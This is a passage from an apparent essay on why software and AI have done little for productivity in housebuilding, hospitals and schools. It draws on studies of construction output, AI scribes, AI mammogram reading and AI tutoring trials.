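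Counting houses avoids the price index. Between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, the number of single-family homes completed each year per worker in that branch of housebuilding fell from 2.63 to 2.35. Houses were also getting bigger, so Goolsbee and Syverson counted floor area too. Square feet per worker rose by 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, compares hours of work. Building 100 square feet of house took 85 hours in 1962 and takes about 86.5 today, so a house of 2,500 square feet needs roughly a year's work from one full-time worker. Counting square feet doesn't account for the additional bathrooms, better insulation and stronger walls in today's houses.

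Garcia and Molloy (2025), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, set out to learn how much such improvements could explain. They doubted that productivity could have stood still while builders adopted nail guns, prefabricated parts and design software. They tested the price index for new houses in three ways:

- They priced eight types of house in detail, down to the kitchen countertops, using a guide that builders rely on for estimates. From 1987 to 2019 the cost of these houses rose by 3.2% a year, exactly as fast as the official index.
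- They found that houses which tax assessors rate as high quality sell for about 18% more than otherwise similar houses. Even if every new house had gone from low to high quality between 1987 and 2019, the index would have overstated inflation by only about 0.5 points a year.
- They used a statistical method that infers the possible effect of unseen improvements from the effect of visible ones, such as extra bathrooms. It gave an upper limit of 0.8 points a year.

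Using the highest figure and allowing for other errors, they conclude that official statistics understate productivity growth in construction as a whole by less than three quarters of a percentage point a year. With this correction, productivity is flat between 1987 and 2019 instead of declining.

The strongest case for blaming measurement comes from a 2018 study in which Bureau of Labor Statistics economists built better price indexes for particular kinds of construction. According to IIBEC's *BLS study touts construction productivity*, they found that output per hour rose by 1.1% a year in single-family housing and 3.7% in apartment buildings between 1987 and 2016, and by 5.3% a year in industrial buildings between 2006 and 2016. But the four construction industries that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) tracks in this way employ only about an eighth of the sector's workers, so productivity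 could still have done badly in the rest of construction. The decline since the 1980s may be largely a statistical error, but the evidence for weak growth in the sector as a whole is much harder to attribute to measurement.

### What free design and paperwork would save

*Cost of Constructing a Home* (Lynch, 2025) reports a survey of American housebuilders that breaks down the price of a typical new house. The survey does not separate labour from materials, so the table uses Potter's estimate that each accounts for about half the cost of building.

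| | Cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Land, ready to build on | $91,000 | 13.7% |
| Materials | about $201,000 | 30% |
| Site labour | about $201,000 | 30% |
| Architects and engineers | $6,500 | 1.0% |
| Permits, inspections and other local fees | $20,300 | 3.0% |
| Builder's overhead | $38,200 | 5.7% |
| Finance, marketing and sales commission | $34,800 | 5.2% |
| Builder's profit | $73,000 | 11.0% |
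| Total | $665,300 | 100% |

Free design would cut the price by 1%. If software also eliminated the builder's entire overhead, the saving would reach 6.7%, or about $45,000. That estimate is high, because overhead usually includes costs such as insurance and office rent as well as paperwork. But the table counts subcontractors' own paperwork as site labour. If that paperwork were a tenth of site labour, making it free would save another 3%. Only 41 builders gave usable answers, and their houses were more expensive than average, so the shares are approximate.

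Builders could save the same $45,000 by using 22% fewer hours of site labour. If output per hour on site grew by 2% a year, this reduction would take about 13 years, and the savings would keep growing afterwards. Better information might also reduce the physical work itself. If a more accurate plan let crews build the same house with 10% less labour and material, the price would fall by 6%. The larger gain would come from reorganising the work, as it did with motors in factories and computers in trucks.

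### Small projects and small firms

Construction has improved quickly before. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of homes built per American construction worker changed little between 1900 and the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970, and then fell. Levitt & Sons, the best-known builder of the boom, ran an assembly line in which the workers moved from house to house. It divided housebuilding into 26 steps and sent a separate team through thousands of nearly identical houses for each step. Without computers, it was finishing more than 35 houses a day in 1948 on former farmland on Long Island.

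D'Amico and colleagues blame local land-use rules for much of what followed. In their model, the chance that a town approves a project of *b* homes is

(b₀/b)^ρ

where b₀ is the largest project sure of approval and ρ measures how strict the town is. If b₀ is one home and ρ is 0.5, a project of 100 homes has only a 10% chance. Builders respond by proposing smaller projects. Since an owner can't supervise dozens of scattered sites as well as a few large ones, firms stay small too, and small firms have less reason to invest in new methods. Suppose a design system costs $100,000 to buy and learn. That adds $10,000 to the cost of each house for a firm that builds ten, but only $100 for a firm that builds a thousand.

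About two fifths of workers in single-family housebuilding are in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. Housebuilders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. D'Amico and colleagues assume that half of this difference is due to size itself, and estimate that housebuilders would then be about 60% more productive if their firms were as large as manufacturers. Large builders may hire more subcontractors, who do not count as their employees, which would make them look more productive than they are.

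The direct link with regulation is weaker. An increase in strictness from Atlanta's level to San Francisco's is associated with about 5% less revenue per construction worker. Garcia and Molloy found that productivity had grown more slowly in cities with stricter rules, and that slow permit approval was the aspect of regulation most closely linked to this. But regulation and other local characteristics together explained only about a quarter of the differences in growth between cities. In roughly 80% of states, productivity growth in single-family housebuilding was near or below zero, so lenient rules have not been enough to produce rapid improvement.

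In Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated*, the economist Elsie Peng estimates that since the 1960s regulation has reduced construction productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, while new technology has added 0.8. The precision is doubtful because she derives the effect of regulation by comparing countries that differ in many other ways. But if the estimates are even roughly right, regulation has offset most of the gain from technology.

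### Why houses are hard to make in factories

Potter puts more weight on the nature of the work. Building sites differ in slope, soil and climate, and around 20,000 local authorities in the United States issue permits under different requirements. Americans buy about 15 million cars a year but build only about a million single-family homes, so a housebuilder has fewer chances than a carmaker to repeat the same operation.

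Companies have tried many times to solve this problem by moving the work into factories. According to Goldman Sachs, prefabricated homes made up about a third of new American housing at their peak between 1960 and 1970, but they account for only 5% now. Potter explains that a factory-made house has costs that an ordinary house does not. The maker must divide it into pieces that fit on a truck, strengthen them for the journey, and pay a crew to join them on site. Because transport is expensive, each factory can serve only customers within about a day's drive, which keeps it too small to gain much from mass production.

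Garcia and Molloy are more hopeful. They note that factories get much more output from each worker and suggest that building codes and other regulations may have kept factory-built homes uncommon. Governments can change those rules, but doing so would not make a prefabricated bathroom easier to transport by road.

Divided responsibility is another obstacle. Subcontractors worked 44% of the hours in single-family construction and 85% in industrial building, according to IIBEC. Potter says they work from sparse drawings and fill the gaps with custom and experience. A new method requires fuller drawings and retraining, and if a crew misunderstands it, the project may go far over budget. The firm that pays for the change may not be the one that saves time. But subcontracting cannot be the whole explanation, since industrial building relies on it most and has the fastest measured productivity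 growth.

### Software and robots on the building site

A digital building model addresses the problem of sparse drawings by giving designers a shared three-dimensional plan, in which they can notice that an air duct runs through a beam before anyone cuts the steel. Scheduling software works out when each trade can start, drones photograph a site so managers can measure progress, and AI tools can draft documents or estimate quantities from drawings. These tools help the people who put up the building but do not replace them.

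National statistics record construction firms' combined stock of software and research, but not what each tool has achieved. Goolsbee and Syverson found that this stock had grown faster than in the economy as a whole since 1970, while construction productivity fell further behind. The stock remains small, however, at 4.0% of construction's capital in 2020, compared with 7.4% for the whole economy. These figures are evidence against a large automatic benefit from buying software, but they cannot show what a firm would gain from using it thoroughly.

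Evidence on individual tasks suggests that some productivity gains did not carry through to whole buildings. A 2002 study of 200 construction tasks, which Garcia and Molloy cite, found that output per hour had risen by an average of 31% between 1976 and 1998. But Potter looked at 40 tasks between 1954 and 2003 and found no average improvement, so even the task-level gains are uncertain. If they were real, extra tasks and safety measures may have offset them. The average single-family house took 6.2 months to build in the mid-1980s and 7.0 months in 2019, so other delays evidently outweighed any time saved by better scheduling.

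More recent official figures show that construction productivity fell by another 0.3% a year between 2019 and 2023, although the pandemic made the data less reliable. These figures are too early to show the effect of the AI tools and site robots of 2025 and 2026. The best evidence on those would come from trials that compare similar projects with and without them and count every hour worked, including the time people spend moving a robot, setting it up and finishing the corners it cannot reach. A manufacturer's figure for wall area per hour may exclude all of that time.

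Replacing site labour takes robots as well as software, and a robot that does only one job saves little. In the housebuilders' survey, drywall (the plasterboard that lines the inside walls) costs about $14,000 per house, or 2.1% of the price. If half of that is labour, a robot that installed it for free would cut the price by about 1%. If robots instead took over half of all site labour at half the cost, the price would fall by about 7.5%. That would require machines for many trades that can work in cramped, unfinished spaces.

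Construction can become more productive, at least on large projects, as the post-war boom and the recent gains in apartment and industrial building show. For ordinary houses, slow permits, small projects and varied sites seem to limit productivity more than a lack of software does, so construction's record does not show that software is useless to builders. Faster permits and larger projects depend mainly on local politics, as Dourado argued about housing. AI could help more with varied sites. Earlier machines needed repetitive work to be worth their cost, but a robot that could adapt to an unfamiliar site would let builders automate work without first making every house the same.

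## Hospitals and clinics

Hospitals do physical and face-to-face work, but they also handle a lot of information. A single prescription can involve a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and a misunderstanding between them can harm the patient. In 2005 the research organisation RAND estimated that information technology could save the American health system between $142 billion and $371 billion over 15 years. From 2009 the federal government spent about $30 billion to get doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records, which replace the paper chart. Fewer than one in ten hospitals had these records before the spending began, and nearly all had them by 2014.

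Healthcare IT did not produce the predicted savings. *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers* (Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen, 2021) reviewed the research and found modest improvements in patients' health, often after several years. Costs tended to rise, especially at first.

### Why electronic records did not save money

Agha (2014), in *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality*, analysed 2.5 million admissions to 3,900 American hospitals between 1998 and 2005. After a hospital adopted the technology, its billed charges rose by 1.3%, a result just short of statistical significance. Agha found no savings even five years after adoption, and little change in deaths, readmissions or harm from drugs.

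Hospital software, like electric motors, was easier to buy than to use well, and its effect on costs varied by area in ways that average results don't show. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues, 2014) studied the operating costs of thousands of hospitals from 1996 to 2009. Costs rose at first almost everywhere. Three years after adoption, they had fallen at hospitals in areas with a lot of information technology, where it was easier to hire people who could make the software work. Elsewhere, costs were still higher after six years.

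Electronic records also gave doctors more typing. With a paper chart, a doctor could scribble an order or dictate a note for a clerk or medical transcriptionist to process. With an electronic record, she usually enters both herself. American insurers pay more for complex diagnoses and thorough examinations, so she also has to document these to collect the higher payment. Her typing helps the pharmacist, the billing office and the next doctor, but it takes up her own time. According to Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care.

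In a study of 87 doctors at 12 clinics, which Bronsoler and colleagues describe, the effect of electronic records varied by specialty. Internists, who look up a lot of information, did 1% more billable work after settling in with the records. Paediatricians and family doctors, who have to enter a lot of information, did 2% and 5% less. Meanwhile, the number of medical transcriptionists fell, and so did their relative pay. The software replaced some typists, but doctors, who earn far more, took over part of their work.

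Hospitals also used the records to bill more effectively. In four states, hospitals recorded patients as sicker after introducing electronic ordering, but only if they were outside a Medicare programme that audits inflated bills. Better information also did not reliably prevent unnecessary tests. *Electronic health records and the frequency of diagnostic test orders* (2017) found that doctors with electronic records ordered more tests than doctors without them.

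### Trials of AI note-taking

An AI scribe is meant to save doctors from typing up their notes. A phone records the conversation between doctor and patient, and an AI model drafts the note for the doctor to correct and sign. Two randomised trials in the journal NEJM AI tested such scribes in outpatient clinics.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), by Paul Lukac and colleagues, reports a two-month trial with 238 doctors from 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). One group could use an AI scribe called Nabla, another could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and a third worked without a scribe. Nabla reduced the time spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the third group, while DAX made no clear difference. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users spent 41 seconds less on the average note than before,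 but the doctors without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster. The difference of 23 seconds per note adds up to less than eight minutes over a day with 20 patients.

The doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular use might save more time. Burnout scores improved by about 7% in both scribe groups, including the one with no clear time savings.

The Wisconsin trial was smaller, but its participants used the scribe more. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to start using a scribe called Abridge in one of three waves. After the researchers removed a few extreme values, the scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day, but the saving in work outside normal hours was no longer statistically significant.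 The share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, though everyone in the trial had volunteered and knew whether they had the scribe.

Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote the Rotenstein study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the saved minutes may not be the main reason doctors felt better. In interviews at Wisconsin, doctors described paying more attention to the patient and feeling less mental strain, and patients noticed the difference. A consultation in which the doctor looks at the patient instead of a screen is a better service, but productivity statistics count it as the same visit.

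Doctors may also overestimate how much time they save. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) found that the vast majority of doctors with a scribe thought they spent less time on documentation, but the largest actual savings were among doctors who had been spending the most time on it. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes cut documentation from 36% to 11% of the visit in a simulated clinic, a far bigger reduction than real clinics have seen, but visits did not become clearly shorter overall.

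### From saved minutes to extra patients

Both randomised trials focused on time and well-being. Evidence on how many patients doctors see comes mainly from studies that compare doctors who chose to use a scribe with colleagues who did not. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation than they otherwise would have. They also saw about half a patient more per week, an increase of 1.7%.

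For a doctor with 24 hours of appointments a week, the saving is 48 minutes, enough for two short visits. Doctors evidently used most of that time for something other than visits. Total time on the electronic record fell less than documentation time, so they probably spent some of the difference checking drafts, answering messages and reading test results. Primary care clinicians saved 27 minutes, the most of any specialty group, but their visits did not clearly increase. None of the five health systems required anyone to book more patients.

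In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat larger gain of 0.8 visits a week at the University of California, San Francisco, one of the five systems in the Rotenstein study. Doctors with a scribe billed for about $3,000 more a year. Part of this came from higher billing per visit, and the researchers could not tell whether the doctors had provided more care, recorded it more accurately or exaggerated it. If scribes raise billing without giving patients anything extra, insurers pay more for the same care.

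Emergency departments may gain more from AI scribes than clinics with fixed appointments. GOSH, the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London, led a study of an AI scribe at nine sites covering more than 17,000 patient encounters. Appointments became 8.2% shorter, and emergency clinicians saw 13.4% more patients per shift. St George's' *Emergency department clinicians able to see more patients* reports the same figure for its own department. These are the hospitals' own announcements and deserve less weight than a randomised trial, but there is good reason to expect a difference, because an emergency department usually has someone waiting and a doctor who finishes early can start on the next patient. In a clinic with fixed appointments, a few spare minutes after each visit don't let the doctor see anyone else unless the manager changes the timetable.

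Even if emergency doctors write their notes faster, a patient who needs a bed still has to wait in the emergency department when every ward is full. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) argues that shortages of staff, beds and diagnostic capacity can outweigh the benefits of new technology. It notes that British health care productivity was still below its pre-pandemic level despite larger budgets.

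The clearest saving came from replacing human scribes. The University of Wisconsin's health system had paid remote scribes to listen to visits and type the notes. After it extended the AI scribe to 556 clinicians, the number using human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and spending on them fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who switched. Afshar and Baumann do not report the cost of the AI licences, which would reduce the saving. A clinic whose doctors had always typed their own notes would not save this money.

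### AI reading of mammograms

AI can take over part of a doctor's task in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, compared this double reading with AI-supported reading in about 106,000 women. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

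Radiologists made about 61,000 readings in the AI group and 110,000 in the other group, a reduction of 44%. They also found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per thousand women compared with 5.0. Some of these might never have caused harm, so the researchers waited to see how many cancers appeared between screenings, after an apparently clear result. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, according to results published in The Lancet in January 2026. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that reading with AI was no worse by this measure. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive tumours among these cancers.

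This result is better than that of the scribe trials, because the hospital gets the same or better service with fewer hours of skilled work. But reading a mammogram is quick. At 50 an hour, the 48,000 readings that AI made unnecessary would have taken about 970 hours, or roughly a minute per woman. Someone still has to position each woman at the machine, and a woman with a suspicious result still needs more scans and perhaps a biopsy and surgery.

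The saving also depends on how a hospital arranges the work. In the United States, federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret a screening mammogram, and usually only one radiologist reads it, so there is no second reader for software to replace. If the software only gives that radiologist more marks to check, the reading may take longer. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a research review, cites one study in which software for detecting abnormalities on scans increased the workload.

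### Why hospitals still want radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Demand for radiologists rose instead. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 article for the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes were offering a record number of places and that radiologists' average income had risen by 48% since 2015.

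One reason is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers observed radiologists at three hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The radiologists also supervised scans, carried out procedures, taught, and discussed cases with other doctors. Suppose AI cut reading time for every kind of scan by 44%, the same percentage by which it cut readings in the Swedish trial. A radiologist's total work would then fall by 16%. If the number of scans grew by 4% a year and the rest of the work grew with it, demand for radiologists would return to its original level in less than five years.

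The number of scans has been growing because populations are ageing and doctors find more uses for imaging. Cheaper and faster reading of scans can add to this growth. A doctor may order more scans when results arrive the same day instead of a week later. Demand may rise as the price falls, as it did for calculation, and hospitals can employ more radiologists even though each scan needs less of their time.

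Hinton's forecast also assumed that software would read whole scans, but most early products looked for one condition, such as a stroke or a lung nodule. A hospital that bought one still needed a radiologist to check the image for everything else. More general AI models could do that check too, but hospitals and insurers would still want a doctor to be legally responsible for the report.

### What software could save a hospital

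Pay made up about 56% of American hospitals' costs in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association. A 2014 study led by David Himmelstein put administration, including the pay of administrative staff, at 25% of hospital spending. The table uses this 25% figure. Its other shares are round numbers for an imaginary hospital, and both columns of savings are assumptions.

| Part of a hospital's work | Share of every $100 spent | Cautious saving | Ambitious saving |
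|---|---|---|---|
| Administration: billing, scheduling, management | $25 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Diagnosis: scans and laboratory tests | $10 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Bedside care and surgery | $40 | $0.80 | $4.00 |
| Drugs and medical supplies | $15 | $0 | $0.30 |
| Buildings, equipment and upkeep | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $100 | $3.80 | $13.30 |

The cautious column assumes that software saves 10% of the hours spent on administration, 5% on diagnosis and 2% on bedside care. The 2% is about what the scribes achieved. Clinicians in the Rotenstein study spent about three and a half hours on electronic records outside each eight hours of scheduled appointments, so the 16 minutes saved was roughly 2% of their working time. The ambitious column assumes that software does 30% of administrative work, and that clinicians spend a fifth of their hours on records and software halves that time. Both columns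 assume that the hospital turns the saved hours into fewer staff or more patients.

Hospital care costs about 5.5% of American GDP, so the ambitious saving would be worth about 0.7% of GDP. That is a lot for one industry, but rising pay would eventually cancel it, as at the care home with free software. Pay rises of 3% a year would use up the ambitious saving in about eight years and the cautious one in a little over two.

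Most of the saving comes from administration, because in bedside care software can help only with the paperwork. A nurse still has to wash a patient, change a dressing and find a vein. Bronsoler and colleagues report that nurses and health care assistants made up more than two fifths of the American health care workforce in 2015, while clerical workers and managers made up about a fifth. Machines that lift patients might save some of the bedside work. But California law sets a minimum number of nurses for each kind of ward, so a hospital there could not cut its nursing staff below that level even if the nurses had less to do.

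### Payment rules and legal responsibility

The large saving on administration is also uncertain, because much of the paperwork comes from how hospitals are paid. Himmelstein and colleagues found that administration took 25% of hospital spending in the United States but only 12% in Canada and Scotland, although computers were available in all three countries. Canadian and Scottish hospitals receive most of their money as an overall budget instead of billing for each patient. Simpler payment rules, without any AI, might therefore save an American hospital about as much as the ambitious software case.

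If the rules stay the same, cheaper paperwork may lead hospitals and insurers to exchange much more of it. A hospital can use AI to write an appeal against every refused claim, and an insurer can use AI to look for reasons to refuse more claims.

Many American doctors and hospitals also earn more when they provide more care, so they have little reason to adopt a tool that prevents visits. When a tool lowers their costs, they can keep the saving until insurers negotiate lower prices. But there are obstacles besides payment. Britain's National Health Service does not have to dispute every bill with private insurers, yet it spent about $16 billion in the 2000s on an electronic records programme that failed.

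Legal responsibility also limits savings. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, mostly by leaving something out. As long as the doctor is responsible for the note, she has to read it, which limits how much time a scribe can save. A hospital could drop this check only if the AI made fewer mistakes than doctors do and someone else, such as the supplier, accepted liability. The AI may well become accurate enough, but shifting liability requires courts, insurers or legislators to act.

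### Drugs and self-care

These limits apply to making a hospital run better, and they matter less if patients never need the hospital. Dourado, who placed his hopes for medicine in drugs, wants to "get humans out of the loop entirely".

Antibiotics for tuberculosis saved more labour than any improvement in nursing could have, because they made long stays in sanatoriums unnecessary. Patients had once spent months or years there, resting under nurses' care. After effective antibiotics appeared in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers in Madras randomly assigned patients to a year of drug treatment in a sanatorium or at home. They reported in 1959 that the patients at home had recovered about as well, despite poor food and crowded housing. Sanatoriums in many countries then closed or found other uses.

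A drug also resembles software in being expensive to invent and usually cheap to copy. Drugs and supplies are only $15 of every $100 the imaginary hospital spends, but a new drug can reduce spending on everything else. If better drugs prevented one admission in ten, the hospital would save a tenth of its costs for diagnosis, bedside care, drugs and supplies, or $6.50. Each new drug could add to that saving, but once a hospital has eliminated its paperwork, it can't save any more there.

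Patients may wait a long time for the lower price, because a patent lets the maker charge far more than it costs to make a drug. When sofosbuvir, which cures most cases of hepatitis C, went on sale in the United States in 2013, a standard course cost $84,000. The drug spared some patients a liver transplant, but insurers had to pay for it years before they would have paid for the operation.

AI could speed up invention, but researchers still have to test each drug on people. About nine in ten of the drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would need to test five candidates for each approved drug instead of ten. This would save a lot of money but would not shorten the trials. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as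 lower cholesterol. Dourado quotes an engineer who thought the industry could take decades to become more efficient.

Self-care replaces paid work much as the washing machine did. A person with diabetes can wear a sensor that tracks her blood sugar, and an AI model can answer questions that once required a visit to the doctor. But it might also lead people to see a doctor about symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, so the number of visits could rise or fall.

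The case for drugs and self-care is stronger for particular diseases than for health care as a whole. American health spending rose from 5% of GDP in 1960 to nearly 18% in 2020, even though many new drugs replaced operations and hospital stays in that period. People who no longer die of one disease live long enough to develop another, and richer societies choose to buy more care. Drugs have so far done least for conditions such as advanced dementia, in which patients need someone with them for much of the day. Unless that changes, AI could make people much healthier without reducing the number of nurses in hospitals and care homes.

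## Schools and tutoring

Schools, like hospitals, spend most of their money on people. Pay and benefits account for nearly four fifths of the running costs of American public schools. What schools produce is learning, so their labour productivity is roughly

learning per teacher = pupils per teacher × learning per pupil

If a school with 600 pupils cuts its teaching staff from 30 to 24, each teacher has 25 pupils instead of 20, an increase of 25%. If each pupil then learns 20% less in a year, the amount learned per teacher stays the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so the school is cheaper to run but no more productive. Productivity rises only if learning per pupil falls by less than 20%. Most trials of educational technology measure how much pupils learn, but schooling becomes cheaper only if schools also employ fewer adults per pupil, or less expensive ones.

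Researchers usually report test-score gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD moves an average pupil past about four of every 100 peers.

### Laptops in Peru and learning software in India

The One Laptop per Child programme gave children in poor countries their own cheap computers. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of the programme in 318 rural primary schools in Peru. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* reports that it had no effect on achievement after 15 months.

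*Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) used ten years of records from 531 schools to examine whether laptops helped pupils over a longer period. Pupils who received laptops became better at using computers, but they did no better academically and were no more likely to finish school or go to university. Their teachers had some training but made limited use of technology in class.

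Software called Mindspark did much better in India. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education*, used a lottery to offer pupils in Delhi free places at after-school Mindspark centres. After four and a half months, the winners were ahead by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. The trial was fairly small, with 619 pupils according to J-PAL's *Disrupting Education*.

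The likely reason is that Mindspark matched its exercises to what each pupil could already do. Muralidharan and colleagues found that pupils were several grades behind the official curriculum and fell further behind every year. A pupil who never understood fractions learns little from an algebra lesson, even if she owns a laptop. Mindspark could give her exercises on fractions while the pupil beside her did algebra, which one teacher can hardly do for a class of forty.

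de Barros and Ganimian (2021), in *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning*, tested the effect of matching itself. After nine months, exercises matched to each pupil's level had made no difference to the average pupil, but the weakest pupils had gained 0.22 SD. Matching therefore seems to matter most for pupils who are far behind.

The Delhi centres also gave pupils extra hours of teaching, and an instructor taught them in small groups for half of each session, so not all of the gains came from the software. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, later tested Mindspark within the normal timetable of public schools, on a sample more than 20 times as large. Pupils gained 0.22 SD in maths and 0.20 SD in Hindi after 18 months. Progress was much slower than in Delhi, but it did not depend on a longer school day, so it is better evidence of a productivity gain.

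### Trials of AI tutors

An AI model can respond to a pupil's own words, which Mindspark's ready-made exercises could not, but it can also do the exercise for her. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. One group practised maths with unrestricted access to GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and a third without AI.

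According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with unrestricted access solved 48% more practice problems than the group without AI but scored 17% worse on a test. Pupils whose version gave hints instead solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test. Measured by completed exercises, productivity rose sharply in both groups, even though pupils had learned the same amount or less. A more capable model would not solve this problem, because it would give pupils the answers even more reliably.

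AI tutoring has done better with a human tutor in charge. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. When a pupil made a mistake that suggested a misconception on Eedi's maths website, a chat opened with either a human tutor or an AI model whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. The tutors approved 76% of the AI's messages with at most a tiny edit, and pupils who chatted with the AI did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor. Google and Eedi have an interest in this result, and a tutor still had to read every AI message. The human tutors could only type, which may have removed some of their advantage.

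A more recent British study compared AI with one-to-one human teaching. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes the AI as fast and largely accurate but less effective than human teachers. The AI may have helped students keep trying with difficult problems, according to China Science Daily (2026), but human teachers were better at helping them master the problems and at reducing stress.

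AI can also advise the tutor instead of talking to the pupil. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a trial in which some tutors received suggestions from an AI model during their sessions. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic, and the system cost about $20 per tutor per year. The least experienced tutors improved most. The researchers estimate that using the system for a full year would raise test scores by only 0.024 standard deviations.

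The largest trial in ordinary schools, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), covered 18 Tennessee middle schools that already ran daily maths sessions for pupils who had fallen behind. Some grades were randomly chosen to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades continued as usual, and most of their schools also used maths software of some kind. Over a school year, the programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD on average. The estimated gain for pupils who took part throughout the second year was 0.14 SD.

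Khanmigo probably contributed little to this gain, because pupils gained about as much per hour of practice as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical pupil asked it for help after only 17% of mistakes. Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the others were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

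Two university trials of AI tools had opposite results. In a University of Maryland trial described in *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Students in those courses became less engaged and got lower grades. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested tools that instructors had designed for their own courses. Among 7,200 students, these tools improved results in supervised exams. They may have worked better because the instructors knew where their students needed help, but the trials also differed in other ways.

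Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 52 studies of AI in education in November 2026. They concluded that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than those who use it to produce their work, but that neither use helps consistently. Some gains lasted up to a week, and the evidence does not yet show whether they last longer.

### Time saved on lesson planning

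Teachers also work outside lessons, and AI can shorten some of that work. In autumn 2025, 464 teachers at 108 English primary schools took part in a ten-week trial of Aila, an AI lesson-planning tool. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that teachers in the Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on planning, 49 minutes less than the comparison group. That group could use other AI tools, so the saving compared with using no AI may be larger. But teachers used Aila less as the trial went on, and fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully influenced their planning and teaching.

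An earlier trial in England found a similar effect with ChatGPT. NFER's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that teachers saved 25 minutes a week on planning science lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. An expert panel, who did not know which materials came from which group, saw no loss of quality.

The Education Endowment Foundation suggests that teachers can spend the saved time on other parts of their job, but this is not a measured result. For a teacher who works 50 hours a week, 49 minutes is 1.6% of her time. She might use it to give pupils more feedback or to go home earlier, so the time saved does not necessarily increase output, as with doctors who use AI scribes.

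A school would also find it hard to turn those minutes into lower costs. Twenty teachers who each save 49 minutes a week save 16 hours in total, about a third of one teacher's week. But those hours are scattered across twenty people's evenings and free periods, and every lesson still needs a teacher. If a lighter workload keeps more teachers in the profession, schools will save on recruitment, but a ten-week trial is too short to show that.

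Help for teachers can also backfire. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which a general teaching-support chatbot lowered achievement among pupils of weaker teachers. *Tutor CoPilot*, by contrast, helped the weakest tutors most, perhaps because it gave them specific suggestions, whereas teachers using a general chatbot have to judge its advice themselves.

### Instruction, motivation and supervision

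Teachers do at least three jobs. They instruct pupils by explaining things, choosing exercises and correcting mistakes. They motivate pupils to make an effort. They also supervise pupils, which includes keeping them safe while their parents are at work.

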